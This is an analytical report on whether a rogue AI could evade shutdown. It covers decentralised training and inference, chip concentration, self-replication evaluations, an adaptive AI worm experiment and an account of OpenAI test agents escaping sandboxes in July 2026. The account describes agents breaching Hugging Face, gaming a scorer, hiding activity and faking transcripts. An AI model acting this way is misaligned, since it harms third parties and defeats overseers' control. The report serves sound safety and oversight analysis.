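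Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, but it had central parts. A validator program scored the submissions and selected which to include. Participants exchanged messages through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare. If Cloudflare had closed those accounts, the run would have stopped until the organisers moved it elsewhere, however many owners and countries were involved.

Two other projects divide the model itself, so that each machine holds only some of its layers. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research reports training an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. The run was 63% as efficient as training on a conventional cluster. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 single chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. That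 test stopped after two days to save money.

Splitting a model's weights across many machines lets people with only one chip take part. Each participant holds only part of the weights, so seizing one machine wouldn't yield a working model, and losing one wouldn't destroy the model.

A common estimate is that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. The table uses this estimate for these runs and adds Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, for comparison. The Grok 4 figure is derived from Epoch AI's estimates.

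| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14, from 30 contributors over the run | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 contributing at a time, each with eight or more chips | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 over the run | 3 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single chips | 7 × 10²⁰ |
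| Grok 4 (2025) | | | xAI's own data centres | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training run used about 1/700 as much computing. The company 0G advertises a system with 107 billion parameters, but describes it as a demonstration of training software.

Training Covenant-72B took roughly a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. At the speed Epoch AI gives, a leading data centre could in principle do that much computation in under half an hour. Covenant-72B scores 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B, which scores 65.6%. The run shows that the method works at this size, but the model is about as capable as a good open-weight model from three years earlier.

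### How far the method could scale

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

To judge whether that was likely, Epoch AI looked at other projects that had pooled many people's computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was faster at its peak than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. A training network with the same speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to GPT-4's training. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips would buy a gigawatt data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

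From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, but probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade. Both comparisons are loose. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulations and AI training make very different demands on a computer, so Folding@home's speed wouldn't carry over directly. Bitcoin's machines can't train models, and people bought them because the network pays their owners. Bitcoin therefore shows how much money a decentralised network can attract if it pays well, but nobody yet knows whether AI training will pay well.

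The growth may already have slowed. Twentyfold growth from the largest runs of 2025 would mean a training run of around 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that to train.

Researchers who have tried to link ordinary institutions also report more trouble than the start-ups do. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models across several university sites, each with its own mix of chips, software versions and firewalls. Many of the firewalls block incoming connections, so the researchers considered a simple peer-to-peer network unrealistic and used a central server in the cloud. They tested only small models, the larger with a billion parameters, and say the main obstacles remain unsolved at the scale open participation would require.

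These limits matter for a rogue AI that had spread across rented or stolen machines and was trying to train a successor. To match Grok 4's training in the time Covenant-72B took, it would need about 18,000 participants as large as Covenant's, or about 140,000 chips. Renting them would cost nearly $900,000 an hour, at the $50 an hour Cruz gives for each participant's eight chips, and someone would notice even if the chips belonged to many companies.

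Further training of a finished model is more realistic than training a new one from scratch. It takes much less computing, and reinforcement learning suits scattered machines, as INTELLECT-2 demonstrated. An AI that escaped with its weights might therefore be able to adjust itself, for example to get better at a particular task, long before it could train a more powerful model.

### Splitting a running model over distant machines

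To survive, an AI only has to run, not train. It could run with a small piece on each of thousands of computers, as people sometimes imagine, but it would be slow.

For each token, the calculation passes through all the model's layers in order. If the layers are on different machines, each machine has to send its intermediate results to the next, and the finished token has to return to the first machine before work on the next token can begin. The messages are small, about 16 kilobytes per token for a model with layers as wide as Covenant-72B's, so more bandwidth helps little. The delay comes from the distance and the equipment along the way.

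Suppose three machines each hold a third of a model and a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between them. Each token needs three trips, or 150 milliseconds, so the model can't produce more than seven tokens a second, even with infinitely fast chips. In practice, BigScience's *Petals*, a program for running models on volunteers' computers, produces up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model and four with a 180-billion-parameter one.

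Six tokens a second is fast enough for a conversation, but an agent may produce 100,000 tokens during a long job, which would take more than four and a half hours at that speed. The machines can handle many separate requests at once, so the network's total output can be much higher, but each line of reasoning still runs at six tokens a second.

Delays become severe when a very large model is split across many small machines. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them would require at least 65 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If the cards were in 65 different homes, 20 milliseconds apart, each token would take 1.3 seconds, and 10,000 tokens would take 3.6 hours.

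A model split across 65 homes would also be fragile. If each home were online 99% of the time, all 65 would be online together only 52% of the time. The network could keep spare copies of every piece, but it would then need several times as many homes. With 65 complete copies of the model, at least one would be online unless all 65 failed at the same time.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, propose a way around the delay. Their model, from the start-up Spheroid Labs, refines a whole passage of text in each trip through the machines, while an ordinary model produces one token. In tests on three machines connected over the public internet, with up to 75.8 billion parameters, it was faster than an ordinary model divided in the same way. But the models they trained to write text were far smaller. The method also wouldn't speed up K3, because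 a developer would have to train a model for it from the start.

Anyone with a suitable server can therefore get better results by running a complete copy than by running part of one spread across many machines. Complete copies can work at full speed and cooperate by sending each other ordinary text and files, which takes little bandwidth. An AI trying to survive would have good reason to spread its layers over home computers only if people had cut off its access to large servers. It might survive that way, but at one token a second it would struggle to act faster than the people looking for it.

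### How concentrated the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, counting only chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. One of the largest sites, which Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, less than 2% of the total. Destroying or switching off any one data centre would therefore leave nearly all the world's capacity intact.

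Ownership is much more concentrated than location, because the largest cloud and AI companies each own many sites. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Kryś and colleagues expect this to continue even if decentralised training improves, because the large companies can adopt any method that works and use it on far more chips.

This concentration is evidence against the idea that an AI could spread without limit. Only companies that governments can easily find can do frontier training, and the same companies could deny an AI most of the hardware it would need to grow. But the concentration may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which so few firms make advanced chips is coming to an end, which would weaken controls built into the chips.

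Concentration helps much less against an AI that is only trying to survive. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, so at that rate the 15.7 million could run about 490,000 copies. If the owners of 99.9% of the chips refused to run the model, the remaining 0.1% could still run about 490 copies, or about five of a model a hundred times as large. These counts are rough because the estimate compares chips by speed, and a model also needs memory.

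### How many owners would have to act

The number of owners a shutdown has to reach depends on what people are trying to stop.

Anyone trying to stop the training of a frontier model needs to reach one developer and perhaps the cloud company that hosts it, even if the training takes place at 20 sites. Stopping a closed model already in service means reaching a few more companies, provided nobody has stolen the weights.

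A decentralised training run involves more owners, but still few enough to count. Covenant-72B had about two dozen active participants at a time, and Pluralis-8B had 330 machines over its whole run. Either Covenant's organisers or Cloudflare could have interrupted its training without contacting any participants. But the organisers publish intermediate versions of the weights, so anyone with enough chips could have resumed training from the latest one.

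Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model such as K3, because nobody knows who still has the file. But the cloud companies that offer it are easy to find, and most of its users would lose access if those companies stopped offering it.

A closed model that escaped would be easier to shut down at first. Most of the servers it could use belong to cloud companies, so a shutdown might have to reach only a few dozen owners. That number would grow if the AI copied its weights to machines owned by others.

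## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves to other machines

Several groups have tested whether AI agents can copy a model to new machines without human help. The groups ran these tests on isolated networks or rented machines. In 2025, agents could do many of the separate steps. In 2026, some agents completed the whole process, though on targets that the researchers had made easy.

### RepliBench

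In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a broad set of tests that divides replication into four abilities.

| Ability | What the AI has to do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of its developer's systems | Move a set of weights to another server despite security measures |
| Getting onto compute | Install and start a copy on another machine | Set up copies across a network that can set up further copies |
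| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power for the copies | Open an account with a cloud company |
| Persisting | Keep access to the machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for coordinating many machines |

There are 20 groups of tasks. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

AISI tested seven models. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A real agent might not get ten attempts, since a failure could alert somebody.

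The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They all failed an identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic security or to set up copies that kept running. Some scores may be too low, because models sometimes identified a task as a simulation and refused to do it, or claimed to have finished work they hadn't started.

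Later models did much better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares models on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The newer models were still weakest at installing copies and keeping access to machines, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

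Scores on separate tasks don't show how often a model could complete them all in a row. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI therefore treats RepliBench mainly as a way of ruling replication out, since a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate itself.

In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model direct access to a second machine and asked it to copy itself there, which it did in 70% of attempts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates this as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. No agent in either study kept replicating through a realistic series of obstacles. The review doesn't cover the 2026 experiments, which tested more of the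 process at once.

### The Palisade experiment

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested breaking in and copying together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an agent a single prompt to break into a particular machine and install a working copy of a model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered a request, whether or not it attacked anything else.

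Palisade tested four open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, along with three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. Models often refused the task, and Palisade excluded those attempts from its headline figures.

| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
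| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
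| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 in nine months. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. With a standard margin of error, the rate is between 2% and 18% for Opus 4 and between 65% and 90% for Opus 4.6.

All of that improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every attempt, but it rarely copied the weights across, and when it did, it often couldn't get the model to run. Opus 4.6 copied the weights in 35 of the 36 attempts it didn't refuse. So Palisade measured improvement at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine, which is ordinary technical work that developers want their models to do well. The targets were too easy to show how much better the models became at breaking into difficult ones.

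Each target had a single simple security flaw and none of the defensive software that companies normally use. It also held login details that real applications rarely store there. The agent didn't have to find its target, which had the right chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues didn't test whether an agent could find such machines on the open internet, which they expect would be the main bottleneck.

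Palisade also supplied the weights. The Qwen models copied their own, which were already on the machine where they started. Claude and GPT-5 run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The 81% is therefore the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 could install Qwen, not itself. If Anthropic had shut down Opus 4.6 afterwards, the target would have been running Qwen but no copy of Opus.

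Copies could make further copies, but less reliably. When Palisade started the 122-billion-parameter model from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, it succeeded in 9% of attempts against a second target and 6% against a third, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. Palisade had prepared all three targets and ended the experiment after the third. Because this was a single successful run, it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed.

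The agents in this experiment had instructions to replicate, so the results don't show whether an AI would try to do so without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves in situations designed to give them a reason. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

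### A worm that runs on the machines it reaches

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Conventional worms exploit flaws that their programmers chose in advance, so people can stop them by fixing those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment with a worm that uses a language model to plan separately for each machine. The researchers withheld the details that would help someone build such a worm.

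In 15 week-long trials, the researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines set up to resemble a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. On average, it spread to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. In the longest chains, copies made further copies for seven generations.

The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025. The researchers haven't disclosed its name or number of parameters, but it fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It made many mistakes, and only about a third of the worm's 954 attempts on machines produced a new copy. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed.

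This test was also easy. Every machine had at least one known weakness and could reach every other machine, and no defensive software was running. The researchers had also written software to handle much of the copying, because the model often made errors when it tried to do this alone.

Most of the copies didn't include the model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a chip that could run it. On the others, the worm ran its control software and sent queries to a model on another machine. At least 15 of the 20 or so infected machines worked this way. To save equipment, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of chips during the main experiment, even after the worm had taken over one of the five machines. In a separate test, the worm started its own model on a captured chip in 69% of 32 attempts.

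Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because a copy that loses its model can send its questions to another. That's true if any one machine is lost, but the worm depended on only a few machines. If the network's owner had cut its outside connections and turned off the five machines with chips, the remaining copies would have had no model to use and could have started again only if they later reached one.

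Some agents also rewrote their own code when an attempt failed. The researchers had expected that an agent might interfere with any control on a machine it had taken over, so they enforced all containment from outside the virtual machines. An off switch inside the worm's software would be unreliable for the same reason.

### Spreading to cheaper devices

If a model could run on household devices, far more machines could host it. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic of whether models could copy themselves without a datacenter. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. A stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. The researchers estimated that small models would match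 GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

In one test, GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model, with 8 billion parameters, across eight machines on an isolated network. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that it reached all eight machines in four out of five runs and seven in the fifth. The test left out some security steps, as KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* points out. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that this isn't self-replication, because the controlling model was running elsewhere. They're right about this experiment, and the same objection applies to Palisade's Claude and GPT-5 results, but not to its Qwen models, which copied themselves in full.

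Zhou and Freeman also bought 15 television boxes for $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. They installed the model themselves, so this tested the hardware, not an agent. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so 10,000 tokens would take about seven hours.

Criminals have controlled far larger numbers of such devices, including one network of two million. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but that together the copies would do only as much work as 40 H100 chips. Removing every copy would be very hard. But an AI left with only such devices would have less computing power than a small company can rent, and each copy would run very slowly.

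### Whether the most capable models are too large to spread

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that a rogue AI would soon be able to spread to thousands of computers, and that nobody could then stop it. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly replied, in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that the test environments were like "soft jelly" and that the results would look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

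In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't currently replicate itself in this way because it needs too much hardware. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would also produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

The models' sizes and hardware requirements support Watkins's view. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two chips. Kimi K3 takes up 13 times as much space and needs at least eight of the newest chips, and machines like that are rarer and usually better guarded. These experiments don't show that an agent could break into one, move more than a terabyte onto it and start the model without anybody noticing.

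One possible answer is that small models will become good enough. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model runs on one chip and succeeded as often as GPT-5.4 when neither refused. If small models keep improving, one that fits on a single chip might eventually be as capable as Mythos is now. But by then the largest models would probably be even more capable, and the people searching for the small one could use them.

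A large model could also leave a smaller one behind, as Claude did with Qwen. This would avoid the hardware problem, but the smaller model would have its own abilities and perhaps its own aims. Whether the original system had survived would depend on how much of it the smaller model had learned.

A better reply is that an AI could rent a suitable machine instead of breaking into one. RepliBench found models strongest at dealing with cloud companies, though they failed the identity check. Cloud customers also normally transfer a terabyte or more of data. Watkins's objection therefore applies strongly to a frontier model spreading through thousands of hacked machines, but less to one that needs only a few copies. To settle this, researchers would have to test whether a frontier-sized model could get its own weights out of a well-guarded system and start a copy on suitable hardware while people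 were watching for it.

### Starting copies and keeping them running

In Crawley and Tanaka's model of an AI population, growth depends on how often copying attempts succeed and how fast people remove existing copies. The experiments measured the success rate under easy conditions. Nobody removed any copies during the experiments.

How far an AI agent spreads depends heavily on how quickly people remove its copies. Suppose each copy tries to copy itself once an hour, roughly the pace of Palisade's demonstration, and succeeds 6% of the time. If the copies never ran out of targets and nobody intervened, one copy would become more than a million in ten days. If people removed 7% of the copies every hour, their number would shrink.

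To remove 7% of the copies an hour, defenders would have to find a typical copy within about 14 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be far too slow. But that figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and one that moves 119 gigabytes and then keeps expensive chips busy should be easier to spot. The supply of exposed machines with suitable chips would also run out long before there were a million copies.

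The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment was much slower, taking about five days to reach half the network, a rate of a little over three machines a day. Staff who noticed it could probably have cleaned machines faster than that, but the worm could have returned unless they also fixed the weaknesses that let it in.

The experiments show that some agents can now copy a model to another machine and start it there without help. To survive, such a system would also need its copies to keep running while people search for them, cut off their accounts and repair the machines they use. RepliBench's persistence tasks come closest to testing this, and 2025 models did badly on them. A direct test would put a team of defenders on the network and measure how many copies they removed each day and whether the remaining copies could replace those lost.

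## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

We can learn more about how people find and stop AI activity from a real incident in July 2026 than from the replication tests, although the agents involved weren't trying to copy themselves. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when they got out of the test environment, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and used machines and accounts at several other companies.

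### What the agents were trying to do

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. It could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its own network. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory and reach the internet through it.

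Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes. But the agents believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the codes.

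OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents and told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed.

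### Timeline

These dates come from OpenAI's report and from Wijk and colleagues. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board. They decide that they don't need to stop the test. |
| 5–6 July | After the agents overload Artifactory, OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it, which erases the messages. |
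| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards. |
| 11–13 July | Agents are active inside Hugging Face's systems. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert goes off at OpenAI. |
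| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in. It tells the public the next day. |
| 23 July | Staff report that the research model's whole family is shut down. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. |

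### Finding out whose agents they were

OpenAI received the alert that led it to its agents eleven and a half days after they had regained internet access. The agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Hugging Face was much faster than the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite, while OpenAI was slightly slower.

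Once the agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's system, they took less than 13 hours to get administrator-level access to several groups of its machines.

Neither company could see the whole incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish, but the company didn't yet know who was running the system. OpenAI had records of everything its agents had done, but didn't know they had broken into anything. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

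OpenAI and Hugging Face realized three days later that their incidents were connected. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

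The agents were fairly easy to trace because their traffic led back to a server belonging to a well-known company that was willing to help. An AI running on a machine rented under a false name would be harder to trace, because the machine's address would be less useful to investigators and its operator might not respond to them.

Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack code. According to The Record, the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

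### Where the agents' activity spread

The agents used systems belonging to several organisations, and each of those organisations had its own part in removing them.

| Where | What the agents used it for | How the use ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network | Exchanging messages, reaching the internet and, later, controlling a research cluster | OpenAI stopped the tests and rebuilt the affected systems |
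| Hugging Face | Running commands on 41 server processes; copying passwords, private data and four private collections of code | Hugging Face locked the agents out and replaced stolen credentials |
| A customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud company | Relaying internet traffic and launching parts of the attack | Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents locked out |
| A user's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Storing stolen credentials, results and attack files | OpenAI began a process to preserve the public files as evidence and remove them |
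| Public text-sharing sites, screenshot services and similar web tools | Passing requests and results | OpenAI blocked outgoing connections from the test machines |

OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, using passwords or keys already exposed online. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

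In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created in the company's own network, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages, and stopped six groups of programs that the agents had started. The staff also wiped the machines they knew the agents had taken over, and began rebuilding a whole cluster along with its database and storage.

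OpenAI could do all of this without anyone's permission. Other companies had to close the agents' access to their own systems, and JFrog, which makes Artifactory, had to fix the flaws in that software. But OpenAI could stop the agents without their help.

### How long the shutdown took

OpenAI stopped the first tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring software. They also took control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account.

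OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed that rule on 19 July, they would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Shutting down the model took much longer than stopping the tests. After four days, staff reported that the whole model family was down, but six days later they found another version. OpenAI describes it as a version with little traffic, which suggests that staff had overlooked it, not that the AI had hidden it. Steve Newman's guess that a company might lose track of its internal copies looks reasonable, since OpenAI took ten days to find this one even though it was searching its own machines for versions of a single model.

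OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests anywhere in the company. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch something new.

This model was also easy to give up because it was a research prototype that only a few employees used, and no customers depended on it. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The company found that the normal ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during the same test. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Sol on sale, but the incident doesn't show whether OpenAI would withdraw a product that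 millions of people use.

### Why the first cleanup failed

OpenAI had already removed the agents' message board once. When it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, it erased the messages, took away the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used to become administrators. It then restarted its tests with the same research model. Within about a day, agents had found a new way onto the internet.

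They didn't need the old messages to do this. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the first message board, and training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions. Erasing the messages did not remove those habits from the model's weights.

Stopping the first model wouldn't have been enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access, without having to repeat the hardest part of the first model's work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the second model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model.

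Counting surviving copies is therefore not enough. A shutdown can remove every copy of a model and still leave passwords, accounts and instructions that help the next model do the same thing, so responders have to remove those too.

### Whether the weights left OpenAI

The agents acted on machines at several companies, but the model choosing their actions seems to have stayed at OpenAI. The sandboxes only carried out the model's actions, so an agent could escape a sandbox without gaining access to the weights.

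OpenAI's report lists what the agents copied, including source code, passwords and private test data, and doesn't mention any model weights. The largest file whose size it gives was 731 megabytes, and the agents were bringing it *into* OpenAI's network. Kimi K3's weights are about 2,000 times as large. The agents' stated aim was to pass a test, which gave them no obvious reason to take weights.

However, OpenAI never explicitly says that no model weights left its systems, and Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how far the agents got into them. An explicit statement would be useful because, by 19 July, the agents had a large collection of keys and administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company quarantined the research model's weights. The company moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the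 copies it found elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. These precautions make sense whether or not it suspected a theft.

If the weights did stay at OpenAI, one company could stop every agent by turning off its own model. Events on 12 July support this. A large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at once, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply before Hugging Face locked anyone out. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause, but think an outside process probably killed those runs.

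The agents had left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched commands and carried them out. Much like the worm copies in Guan and colleagues' experiment that had no model of their own, the program couldn't generate commands itself, so without the agents it was ordinary malicious software.

If a copy of the model had been running at another company, OpenAI would have had to find it and persuade someone else to stop it.

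### Whether the agents resisted

The agents hid some of what they were doing, mainly to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that the agents cared about continuing to run. Some, including one that accepted what another agent called "permadeath", agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat.

When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents waited or told the others that a password no longer worked. One considered making itself a new access key, found that it couldn't, and waited too.

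This is mildly reassuring about these agents, but it makes the incident a poor test of the argument that an AI would avoid shutdown to finish its task. The agents had no warning that OpenAI was about to stop them, so we don't know what they would have done if they had known.

### What this changes about earlier assessments

Earlier in the year, METR had examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that such agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

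The July incident makes the first part of that conclusion look stronger. Hundreds of agents worked together for days on something nobody had asked for, and OpenAI didn't know. It isn't quite an example of what METR described, because OpenAI had started the agents and was paying for the chips they ran on. But the agents did gain the ability to start programs on other people's machines, which is something a rogue deployment would need.

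The incident gives much less reason to change the second part. The agents lasted as long as they did because nobody was trying to stop them. Once OpenAI tried, it could block all new runs of the test within about a day, though finding every version of the model took longer. A harder test would involve agents that had their own copy of the weights, had paid for their own machines and knew people were looking for them.

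### How independent the investigation was

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The three investigators had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts and over a million message-board entries, and they couldn't use the research model that had driven most of the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also stresses that this was a brief review of specific questions, not a full investigation of the causes.

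The investigators had to use AI to read most of the material, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of Sol, worth about $400,000 according to Perrigo (2026) in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. They caught Sol making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the scorer.

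OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

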